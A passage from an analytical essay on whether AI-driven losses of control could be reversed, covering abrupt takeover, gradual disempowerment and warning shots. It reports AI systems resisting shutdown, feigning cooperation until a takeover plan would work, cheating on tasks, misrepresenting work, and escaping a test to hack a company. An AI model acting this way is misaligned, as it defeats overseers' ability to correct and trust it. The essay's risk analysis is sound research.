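Damage can therefore happen faster or slower than the means of repair disappear, and real cases suggest that the speed at which those means disappear matters more for recovery. The Argentine and Ghanaian cases below come from Nord and colleagues, and the Polish one from Bianchi and colleagues. V-Dem cites Turkey as an example of a country that became trapped in authoritarian rule.

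| Case | Damage | Means of repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1962 coup | Sudden | Largely survived, and voters elected a parliament in 1963, although the military banned the Peronists | The index fell from 0.49 to 0.27, then rose to 0.51 by 1964 |
| Ghana, 1981 coup | Sudden | The new rulers reshaped the country's institutions over a decade | No move back towards democracy until 1992 |
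| Poland, from 2015 | Gradual | Elections stayed competitive, but the ruling party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists | The party lost power in 2023, but the Tribunal obstructed reforms |
| Turkey under President Erdoğan | Gradual | The government gained control of the courts and most of the large media companies | No return to democracy by January 2025 |

Argentina and Ghana were damaged at similar speeds, as were Poland and Turkey, but in each pair the country that kept more of its means of repair recovered sooner. Speed alone therefore doesn't explain their recoveries. Four chosen cases can't establish a general rule, but larger samples offer some support. Boese and colleagues found that democracies where courts could restrain the government were less likely to start declining and more likely to survive a decline. Wealth was linked only to avoiding a decline. These are correlations,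 and countries with strong courts may have other protections too.

Argentina also shows that a quick recovery can be fragile. The army stepped aside in 1963 but took power again in 1966, so the earlier coup had left in place an army that could overthrow democracy, as well as the institutions that could restore it.

In the climate models, melting ice is both the damage and the loss of the means of repair, so the two happen at the same speed. Ice reflects sunlight and keeps the region cold, so each part that melts leaves less to keep the rest frozen. An ice cap that melts slowly therefore keeps its ability to recover for a long time. A country, however, can lose its ability to recover well before most people feel any loss. This leaves less time to spare, because the point of no return comes sooner and any response takes longer.

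When a leader has weakened institutions gradually, removing that leader may not be enough to restore them. In Sri Lanka, President Mahinda Rajapaksa spent ten years weakening the courts and strengthening his own office. Maithripala Sirisena defeated him in 2015 on a promise to limit the president's powers, but according to Bianchi and colleagues, Rajapaksa's loyalists still worked in many of the institutions that needed reform. The new coalition was also divided, and in 2018 Sirisena tried to make Rajapaksa prime minister. Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency a year later.

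Reformers in this position have no easy way to restore the courts faster. If they follow the rules for removing loyalists, the loyalists can use those rules to delay them. Breaking the rules may be faster, but it also gives the next government a precedent for removing judges it dislikes.

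## Would an abrupt AI takeover leave any chance to correct it?

Sri Lanka's voters could still remove their president after ten years of weakened courts. People who fear an abrupt AI takeover expect that nobody could remove an AI system once it had taken power. They argue that people would get only one chance, and this argument depends less on speed than the word "abrupt" suggests.

### The argument for a single chance

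The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the central concept in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough for whoever holds it to take over the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky later made the best-known case that people would get only one chance to prevent an AI system from using such a lead against them. He published it in 2022 as *AGI Ruin*, and MIRI, the AI research institute he co-founded, hosts a revised copy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.)

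Put together, the reasoning looks like this:

1. An AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its goals conflict with people's interests.
2. It resists any attempt to change it or shut it down, and people can't overcome the resistance.
3. Its abilities grow so fast that people learn little from weaker systems first.
4. Therefore, developers have to get the system's goals right before it gains the advantage, and they can't try again if they fail.

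Researchers call giving an AI the right goals *alignment*, and Yudkowsky calls the decisive attempt at it the "first critical try". He argues that developers can experiment on weak systems as often as they like, but a bad enough mistake with a powerful one would kill everybody, so nobody could learn from it. He expects a powerful system to resist being shut down because it can achieve almost any goal better if it is still running. MIRI tried and failed to describe an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to make them do so.

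Losing the chance to retry makes alignment much less likely to succeed. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, even if people learned nothing from their failures.

An AI takeover becomes permanent when the system can resist correction, so the conclusion doesn't need the premise about rapid growth. If a system took 30 years to gain its advantage and then defeated every attempt to change it, nobody could undo the loss. A system that seized control of every government's computers in an afternoon, but switched off when its operators told it to, would be terrifying, but people would recover. Rapid growth only makes people less likely to be ready for a takeover.

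Yudkowsky treats having a deadline and having only one critical try as separate problems. He writes that people would be in terrible danger if they had a deadline but could safely retry as often as they liked, and also if they had unlimited time but only one critical try.

### What it would take to resist everyone

Being able to do enormous damage isn't enough to hold power. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because it may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. A system that could shut down every power grid might still lose control once people had rebuilt them. But a system that wiped out humanity and itself would cause permanent harm without ever dominating anyone.

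AI systems also depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says this dependence would end once AI systems were *self-sufficient*, meaning they could maintain themselves and keep growing in number even if a plague killed every human. To do this, they would need mines and factories, and robots to operate them.

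A system that took over before then would still need human workers, who might be able to refuse to work. They might not manage it, since human dictators also depend on workers and often stay in power for decades. But as long as people still ran the power stations, the takeover might be reversible.

Yudkowsky doubts that this dependence would last. In his example, an AI system emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins. The proteins form a tiny factory that builds more advanced machinery, and the system no longer needs human industry. Nobody has built anything like this factory. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that even AI systems far more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments and new supply chains take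 time. If so, AI systems would need human industry for longer, and people would have more time to try to take back control.

### When the chance goes before the takeover

Even a takeover that happened in a day might be the last step of a slower process. As Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover*, the date that matters is when people can no longer change direction, which might come years before AI systems visibly control anything.

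In one scenario, a company keeps a very capable AI system locked away and knows it can't align the system. Competitors are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In another, many narrow AI systems are earning so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow their development. In his last example, AI systems are good at little except persuasion, but propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

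Suppose that people lose their last chance in year 6 but the visible takeover comes in year 10. If they recognise the danger in year 5 and a remedy takes three years, it will be ready in year 8, two years before the takeover but two years too late to work. Survivors might well remember the takeover as a catastrophe that struck without warning and date their loss of control to year 10, although nothing they did after year 6 could have helped.

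Chan and colleagues describe another way this could happen. As AI systems take over the work of building their successors, people could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems. A system with bad goals might also corrupt the systems it helped to build. If it later seized power, the takeover would be sudden, but by then people would have gradually lost the means to correct it.

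Kokotajlo's definition, however, may place the point of no return too early. He defines it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, but others might still be able to act. Two of his examples also depend on political opposition or indifference, which can change quickly after an election or a frightening event.

He also accepts that there may be no single date, because people could lose their influence over several years and may already have begun to. People can therefore easily claim that the point has passed without anyone being able to check this easily. Anyone who claims this should be able to name the actions that would once have worked and explain why they no longer would.

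### Would weaker systems fail first?

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gave the best-known reply to the idea of a sudden leap in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly less powerful one that already has large effects. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above today's rate of about 3%, but it would still give people years of experience with powerful AI before the most dangerous systems arrived.

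If he is right, weaker systems will make smaller mistakes first, and developers can learn from them. Other projects would also always be only slightly behind the leader, and coalitions would act against whoever is in front. Kokotajlo (2019) summarises this view, for which people often cite Christiano, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

Yudkowsky replies that some problems won't appear in weaker systems. A system has no reason to act on a plan to overthrow its developers until it expects the plan to work, and until then it may do best by appearing cooperative. Developers would then see good behaviour from every weak system and conclude that their methods worked. He accepts that developers could try to produce dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, but doubts that they would predict every important kind of it or that their solutions would still work in a far more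 capable system.

Recent systems give Christiano's side some support. Chan and colleagues report that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, although they are nowhere near able to take over. Developers can therefore study some forms of deception now. Yudkowsky guessed that about half of the serious alignment problems might appear only after deception did, and this evidence doesn't refute him.

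Faster progress could also leave fewer weak systems to learn from. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that if AI accelerated AI research, each new release could be a much bigger jump than the last, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harms of systems in between. This could happen even if AI ability grew smoothly over time, because people would encounter systems at very few of the levels along the way.

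Ord adds that acceleration would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If some measure of ability doubled every year, a developer six months ahead would have a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If progress became ten times faster and the lead stayed at six months, the leader's system would be five doublings ahead, or 32 times as capable.

But rivals could also use AI to copy or steal new methods faster, which might shorten the six-month lead. If it fell to 18 days, the ratio would still be 1.4. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that one of the key arguments in his own case for a decisive lead was "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

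Rivals might not need to keep up with the leader if they could sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face anything from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They compare this threat to nuclear deterrence and think it already restrains the major powers. Sabotage could stop a dangerous project whether or not its owners controlled the AI system. But it has to come before the project succeeds, so rivals need to know how far the project has got. Attacking another country's data centres could also start a war that killed many people, which would be irreversible too.

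### Slow adoption and recovery from failure

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through society. They expect the spread to take decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital or an army would want to see a system work reliably on small tasks before trusting it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the inference that a highly capable AI would gain great power.

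They also recommend *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage from failures and recover from them, rather than relying on every system having the right goals. This directly challenges the single-chance argument, because developers get another try if society can withstand a serious failure.

But AI companies can adopt their own systems much faster than hospitals can. Chan and colleagues note that developers can put an improved system to work on AI research almost immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't slow that work. An AI system also doesn't have to wait for permission to use other organizations' computers if it can break into them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left a supposedly isolated test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

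Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that breaking into one company falls far short of holding power against everyone who wants it back. To hold power, a system would need control of physical systems such as power stations and weapons, where AI adoption is slowest. Their view is therefore more persuasive about what happens after an AI system escapes than about whether it escapes. It is weakest if competing governments give AI control of those physical systems early.

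Resilience also works better against some attacks than others. Chan and colleagues expect that defenders in computer security could use AI too, so defence might keep pace with attack. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and administer each dose of vaccine. A society could therefore recover well from AI-driven hacking and still be unable to respond in time to an engineered pandemic.

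### How fast AI research is speeding up

The likelihood of an abrupt takeover depends partly on whether AI can greatly accelerate its own development. In an assessment published on 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues consider whether better software alone could cause an *intelligence explosion*, which they define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

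AI already does much of the work at these companies. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The research and development figures warrant some caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

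Progress could speed up by much less than these numbers suggest. Suppose that a project is a series of tasks, and AI completes a share s of them instantly while the rest take as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

If AI did 26% of the work, the project would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to do half, and a tenfold increase would require 90%. The speedup could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining tasks and can run many experiments in parallel. It could be smaller if AI mostly does the easy parts, or still needs time to do them.

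Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They mention tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that take months. They estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company would have enough computing power for the equivalent of at least millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

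Whether the acceleration then sustained itself would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles the effective number of researchers, but each generation also takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If the first generation takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, then 6.75, and progress keeps speeding up. If each generation took three times as much work instead, the second would take 18 months and progress would slow.

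Researchers summarise this balance in a number called r, which is above 1 when progress accelerates and below 1 when it fades. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. The estimates come from limited data and simple models, so they are very uncertain.

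Other things would probably get in the way. In the example where each generation takes 1.5 times as much work, all the generations together take less than 48 months, however many there are, which would mean infinite progress within four years. Ord shows why this is unlikely. It would require the *generation time*, the time taken to go round the feedback loop once, to approach zero rapidly.

Training a leading model can currently take three months or more. If no generation could take less than three months, the sixth and every later one would take exactly that long. AI research labour in this example would still double every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. That is much slower than an infinite leap, but each doubling would take far less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. Developers might get round the limit by repeatedly improving a model they had already trained.

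Computing power could be a tighter limit. Chan and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone appears impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies has enough data to tell whether they do. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that better data may not settle the disagreement, because experts who make different assumptions about AI research will interpret the same numbers differently. An intelligence explosion may therefore be difficult to detect in advance or rule out.

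For that reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before they are sure. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary with the same title as the paper, includes proposals for a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities and the ability to shut down dangerous research experiments. A speed limit would give people more time to recognise a problem and respond. It wouldn't help them remove a system that already had a decisive advantage, so the ability to shut systems down would have to be in place and tested before then.

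### Definition or argument?

An abrupt takeover is uncontrollable largely by definition, because people can't overcome an AI system that has a decisive strategic advantage and acts to keep it. The claim that a real system could gain and keep such an advantage needs its own argument, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the definition suggests. The claim depends on AI research accelerating, on rivals failing to keep up or intervene, and on AI systems no longer needing human workers.

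The definition does not, however, require a lack of warning. A system could seize power in a day after years of public alarm about its predecessors. There are serious reasons to expect no warning: systems may hide their intentions, some problems may appear only in very capable systems, and companies often use new models internally before releasing them. But the misbehaviour of current systems is already at least some warning. People may still fail to act on it, as NASA's managers failed to act on warnings before the Challenger disaster.

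The scenario also can't count as evidence that sudden harms tend to be irreversible, because only attempts that people couldn't reverse would be called takeovers. If an AI system seized control of a country's networks and people got them back within a week, they would call it an incident or a failed takeover. Similarly, looking only at successful coups can't show how often coups fail.

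## Would gradual disempowerment be as irreversible as a takeover?

In an abrupt takeover, an AI system prevents people from regaining control, but gradual disempowerment may involve no such opponent. The companies, officials and voters who hand over each task could in principle take it back, so anyone who calls the loss irreversible has to explain what would stop them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose the means of regaining control along with control itself.

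### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence matters more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

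Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because employers need their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put pay for labour at around 60% of US output for over a century. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives them a reason to fund schools and extend rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them.

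AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, and left people to do the rest, whereas AI might eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions could then lose customers to one that didn't, and a country could fall behind its rivals in the same way. As people's work became less necessary, their ways of exerting pressure would lose force:

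| Means of pressure | Why it works now | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers lose output until workers return | AI systems can do the work |
| Taxes | Governments need productive citizens for revenue | Most revenue comes from businesses that run on AI |
| Refusing orders | Governments need people to police and fight | Governments can use automated surveillance and weapons |
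| Votes | A government that ignores voters risks losing their taxes, work and obedience | Officials rely on AI to write and apply laws, and ignoring voters costs them less |

In the last step, trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more people. Eventually people can no longer influence what happens to them.

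Disempowered people might still be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy.

The starting claim may be too strong. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many countries they have good pensions and considerable political influence. A government that needed nobody's labour might treat everyone as it treats pensioners now. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers protect pensioners because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. They could add that no group with that leverage would be left to protect everyone else. Nobody knows which view is right, because no government has been in that position.

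### What a tax on AI profits would do

Suppose a government responds to falling wages by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. People can afford food and rent again, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the policy also makes them more dependent on the state just as the state is starting to need them less.

Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 from people's work and 20 from AI companies. If half the workforce stopped working for a year, the government would lose 40. After widespread automation, it raises 10 from people's work and 90 from AI companies, so the same strike would cost it only 5. Citizens then have much less power to withhold money from the government, and they live on a payment that it can reduce.

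This is safe for citizens as long as the government stays on their side. But the government has its own reasons to replace officials and soldiers with AI, and if it later began to ignore citizens, they would have little left to bargain with.

Other remedies have similar problems. If the state regulates AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. If voters get more direct power over the state, anyone who can manipulate voters gains power too.

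The closest real-world comparison is with *rentier states*, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments answer less to citizens when they depend less on taxing them. Norway is an exception, as it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government needed neither. Oil states also differ from other countries in many ways besides their revenue.

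None of this makes the tax a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues suggest it too, and would spend some of the revenue on subsidising human participation in important sectors. That could work better than cash payments alone, because people who keep doing skilled work also keep some of their knowledge and bargaining power.

They nevertheless expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have a reason to evade such limits because they reduce AI's benefits. The limits also work poorly unless most countries adopt them, since otherwise the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the strongest economies.

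### Why the calendar overstates the time left

The earlier calculations of spare time assumed that a response takes equally long whenever people start it. In gradual disempowerment, people would be losing the skills and leverage they need for the response, so a later start would also mean a slower one. A simple way to write this is

spare time = T − t − (r + kt)

Here T is the year by which a remedy has to be working, and t is the year in which people start on it. The remedy would take r years if they started immediately, and each year of delay adds k years to that time.

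Suppose the remedy has to be working by year 20 and would take two years if people started now. If delay didn't slow the response, k would be zero and they could wait until year 18. If every year of delay added a year to the response, k would be 1, and each year of waiting would use up two years of spare time. A response started in year 9 would take 11 years and finish just in time. Year 9 would therefore be the point of no return, although people would still have some control for another 11 years.

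Nobody has measured k, but there are reasons to think it would be above zero. Companies and students have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, so training could decline before AI can do the job. People would also find it harder to force a change once they had lost the ability to strike.

Something similar happens when an elected leader gradually fills the courts with loyalists. But such a leader still needs soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and countries often recover from a decline in democracy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. If AI removed that reliance, recovery would be less likely than the historical rate suggests.

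People might also feel no urgency, because their lives could be improving. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified simulation, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over more and more tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A government that watched for falling wages would see them rise for years while the share of tasks that needed people shrank.

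In this argument, "gradual" means that AI advances without a sudden jump in ability, but the advances could still come quickly. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

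Those numbers are one researcher's judgement and can't be checked against past cases. But if the process took only ten years, it would leave little time to rebuild lost skills. Training a specialist surgeon, for example, can take longer than that.

### Slow erosion with a sudden end

Kasirzadeh's *accumulative hypothesis* describes a different gradual route, in which many smaller AI-related harms weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

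She uses systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance in one part of a system affects the rest. A fault in one AI model might cause errors in other systems that use its output. Those systems could pass on larger errors until the whole network stopped working normally. She expects similar chains to connect the economy, politics and the military.

In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and attackers use networks of hacked household devices against power grids. A country in that condition might not survive a shock it could have withstood 15 years earlier.

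Survivors might blame only the shock and prepare for another like it, as with the storm that struck a group already weakened by slow losses.

The loss would also differ from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because institutions in Kasirzadeh's scenario stop running instead of continuing without people's influence. As Chin and colleagues point out, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If the power grid failed for good, the data centres would fail too, and people would no longer depend on AI. They would have to grow food and restore electricity after most of the people who knew how to do so without AI had retired or died.

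Whether they could do that is a separate question from whether society would collapse. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds, and the timeline in her diagram is only illustrative. Her hypothesis explains how small harms could add up to a very large one, but showing that nobody could rebuild afterwards would take a further argument.

### Counting who can still decide

If people might lose influence without noticing, it would help to measure how much they have left. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the US research organisation RAND, propose a way to do this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model uses *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

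A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would end that power. On a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could reduce people's say in decisions. One is *disenfranchisement*, which means fewer people take part. If AI took over the work of two members of a five-person committee and they lost their seats, any two of the remaining three could decide.

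*AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. Suppose all five people stay, but two AI systems join them with full votes. A majority now needs four of the seven members. Of the 35 possible groups of four, 30 include at least one AI system, even though every person still has a vote.

*Agenda control* is harder to see. The five people keep all the votes, but an AI system decides which options reach them. If it cuts 40 proposals to three, the committee can choose freely among the three without learning what was in the other 37.

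To track such changes, Moon and Boudreaux suggest measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A junta of three generals could fit that description without using any AI, so the coalition's membership matters as well as the number of coalitions.

The definition of the end state doesn't guarantee that it would last. Juntas sometimes give up power or fall apart, so the claim that this coalition would keep power needs further support. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons, some stronger than others.

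One of his reasons is that AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, and might not. This obstacle would be as serious as in a takeover. Another is that people might no longer have the skills to do the work themselves. They could probably relearn them, although perhaps not fast enough to keep hospitals and power stations running. His remaining reason is that AI would be part of so many decisions that removing it would be costly and complex. That makes the loss irreversible only if people would not accept the cost.

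Boudreaux also suggests some warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. He cares most about the trends, because each decision to delegate may be reasonable on its own.

These signs can be ambiguous. If officials used to override 20% of recommendations and now override 2%, the AI system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking. Their employer could find out by planting known errors in the recommendations and counting how many the officials catch. But even a careful official can't override the removal of an option they never saw, so the override rate would be a poor measure of agenda control.

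Moon and Boudreaux's most useful recommendation may be to test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. A hospital might run a ward for a week without its AI systems and see which decisions the staff could no longer make. Repeating this every year would show whether recovery was getting slower, which is roughly what k measures in the formula above.

### Would people let it happen?

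Jedlička doubts that societies would become disempowered without resisting. He argues that people react to what they expect a technology to do, and that their reactions can change how it develops. If enough people believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could instead lead people to prevent the outcome they fear.

He calls this possibility a *social singularity*, a point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. He points to early signs of resistance, including strikes in the creative industries, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI training data. Many of the workers at risk this time are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups.

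Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. If even a few countries kept people in charge of important institutions, they would preserve skills that others could later learn. That would make a permanent worldwide loss less likely, if more powerful countries left them alone.

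He is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh when he says her account contains only feedback that makes things worse. Her diagram of the accumulative route includes temporary recoveries, and she expects citizens to resist government surveillance. But in her account governments respond with even more surveillance, so he is right that she pays little attention to resistance that succeeds. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect AI to help governments predict and stop unrest before it can put much pressure on them.

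The disagreement is partly about timing. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won contract rules about its use because the studios still needed them. If the studios could have produced scripts without them, a strike would have achieved far less. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. So while present resistance is good evidence that people can still change course, it is weak evidence that they could do so after AI had replaced most of them.

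Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why people would wait that long. Mass unemployment would probably provoke strikes and protests while they could still have some effect. But if wages rose until late in the process, as in the simulation, most people would have little reason to protest until their leverage was nearly gone.

Jedlička accepts that resistance could fail, that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades, and that people could still lose control permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological dangers may have been lucky. His objection suggests that gradual disempowerment is less likely to proceed unopposed, but it doesn't show how often resistance would lead to a good outcome.

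### Honest advisers and rich owners

If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, people could ask them whether humans were losing influence and what to do about it. Honest AI advisers might spot the problem years before anyone else. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its user isn't enough, because institutions can drift away from people's interests even when every system does what its user asks.

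Suppose ten competing companies each ask an honest AI adviser whether to replace their staff with AI. Each adviser correctly replies that the company will go bankrupt if it keeps its staff while the other nine replace theirs. It may also correctly warn that workers everywhere will lose their influence if all ten go ahead. No company can act on that warning alone, so they would need an agreement or a law that applied to all of them.

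Aligned AI advisers would also improve the chance of correcting gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. But people who let an adviser choose which remedies they consider would give it control of the agenda, even if it were aligned.

Owners of capital might also keep their power. Someone who owned shares in AI companies would still receive profits and could vote to replace the managers. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that ownership isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

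Owners can become richer and still lose influence. Suppose they hold half of an economy worth 100. If their wealth doubles while the economy grows to 1,000, their share falls from 50% to 10%.

That wouldn't happen to owners whose investments grew as fast as the economy, and a landowner who had bought enough railway and factory shares might have kept up. The landowners also lost power to other people, so their case doesn't show that people as a whole would lose power to AI. A better reply is that ownership depends on courts and police. If those institutions no longer needed people, a share certificate might not protect its owner.

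Even if the owners of capital kept control, most people would have little of it, because they own little capital. Chin and colleagues note that control is relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it. If a few thousand shareholders decided everything, that might not count as the disempowerment of humanity, but nearly everyone would be as powerless as if AI systems were in charge.

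### What would make the loss permanent?

Depending on AI is different from being unable to stop depending on it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. A patient under anaesthetic can't influence what happens to them, but will almost certainly wake up and be able to again. Someone who has signed an irrevocable agreement to give away their fortune next year still controls the money today, but will permanently lose that control when the agreement takes effect.

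A society could hand over most of its decisions to AI and still be able to take them back, but it would need institutions that could change the rules and working alternatives to the AI systems. Another society might still make most of its own decisions while losing both. Measuring only how much people delegate would make the first society look worse off, although the second is closer to losing control permanently.

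The evidence for the gradual scenario is much better for its early steps than for its permanence:

| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| People hand tasks to AI when it is useful | Observed, for example in the writing of software |
| Governments that need citizens' taxes less also answer to them less | Observed in some oil states, though other causes may contribute |
| Wages could rise for years and then collapse | Modelled, using simplified assumptions |
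| AI could gain influence over decisions without anyone losing a vote | Modelled, and easy to show with a small committee |
| Strikes and votes would lose most of their force | Argued from why they work now |
| People could never regain control | Argued, with no observed case |

The last claim holds only if some obstacle to recovery is permanent. Lost skills are a weak candidate, because people could relearn them if they had enough time and could still get food and electricity. Competition is a stronger candidate, since a company or country that went back to human decision-making might lose out to its rivals. But rivals can make agreements, as governments did to protect the ozone layer, and the competitive pressure would also end if one of them defeated the rest.

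The most convincing obstacle to reversing gradual disempowerment is force. If automated police and armies could defeat any attempt by people to regain control, and nobody could order them to stand down, the loss would be as irreversible as an abrupt takeover. The institutions that ran on AI would have a decisive advantage over people, even if no AI system had ever planned to get one.

Before that point, reversing gradual disempowerment would probably be slow and difficult rather than impossible. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene now, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. People would therefore have more opportunities to correct it than in a takeover without warning. But they would have to act while AI was still making most of them richer, and well before anyone could prove that people were losing control.

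## Do alarming AI incidents lead to correction?

People who are slowly losing control to AI may never become frightened enough to act. A sudden AI incident could frighten them into fixing its cause, and their fear would then make that danger less harmful.

Suppose two dangers each have a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100, so each has an expected harm of 20 if nobody intervenes. One causes a frightening accident early on, after which people have a 70% chance of fixing the cause in time. The other alarms nobody, and people have only a 20% chance of fixing it. Expected harm falls to 20 × 0.3 = 6 for the frightening danger, but only to 20 × 0.8 = 16 for the quiet one. The frightening danger does less harm because people worried about it, but a historian might later see the lower harm and mistakenly conclude that they had worried about the wrong danger.

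An alarming AI incident can lead to correction only if it leaves people able to act. An irreversible takeover would frighten people too late, so correction depends on a *warning shot*, a limited AI incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to correct it.

### Accidents as signals

Slovic argued in 1987 that people treat some accidents as signals of future trouble. A train crash may kill many people and cause little wider concern, because people understand trains and don't expect the crash to lead to something worse. A small accident at a nuclear plant can cause enormous concern if people take it as a sign that a catastrophe is coming. He found that an accident's signal value was related to the hazard's scores on the dread and unknown factors.

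His best-known example is the partial meltdown in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) said that its radiation would probably kill nobody, but that few accidents in US history had cost society so much. Regulation became stricter, reactors around the world operated less, and more people opposed nuclear power.

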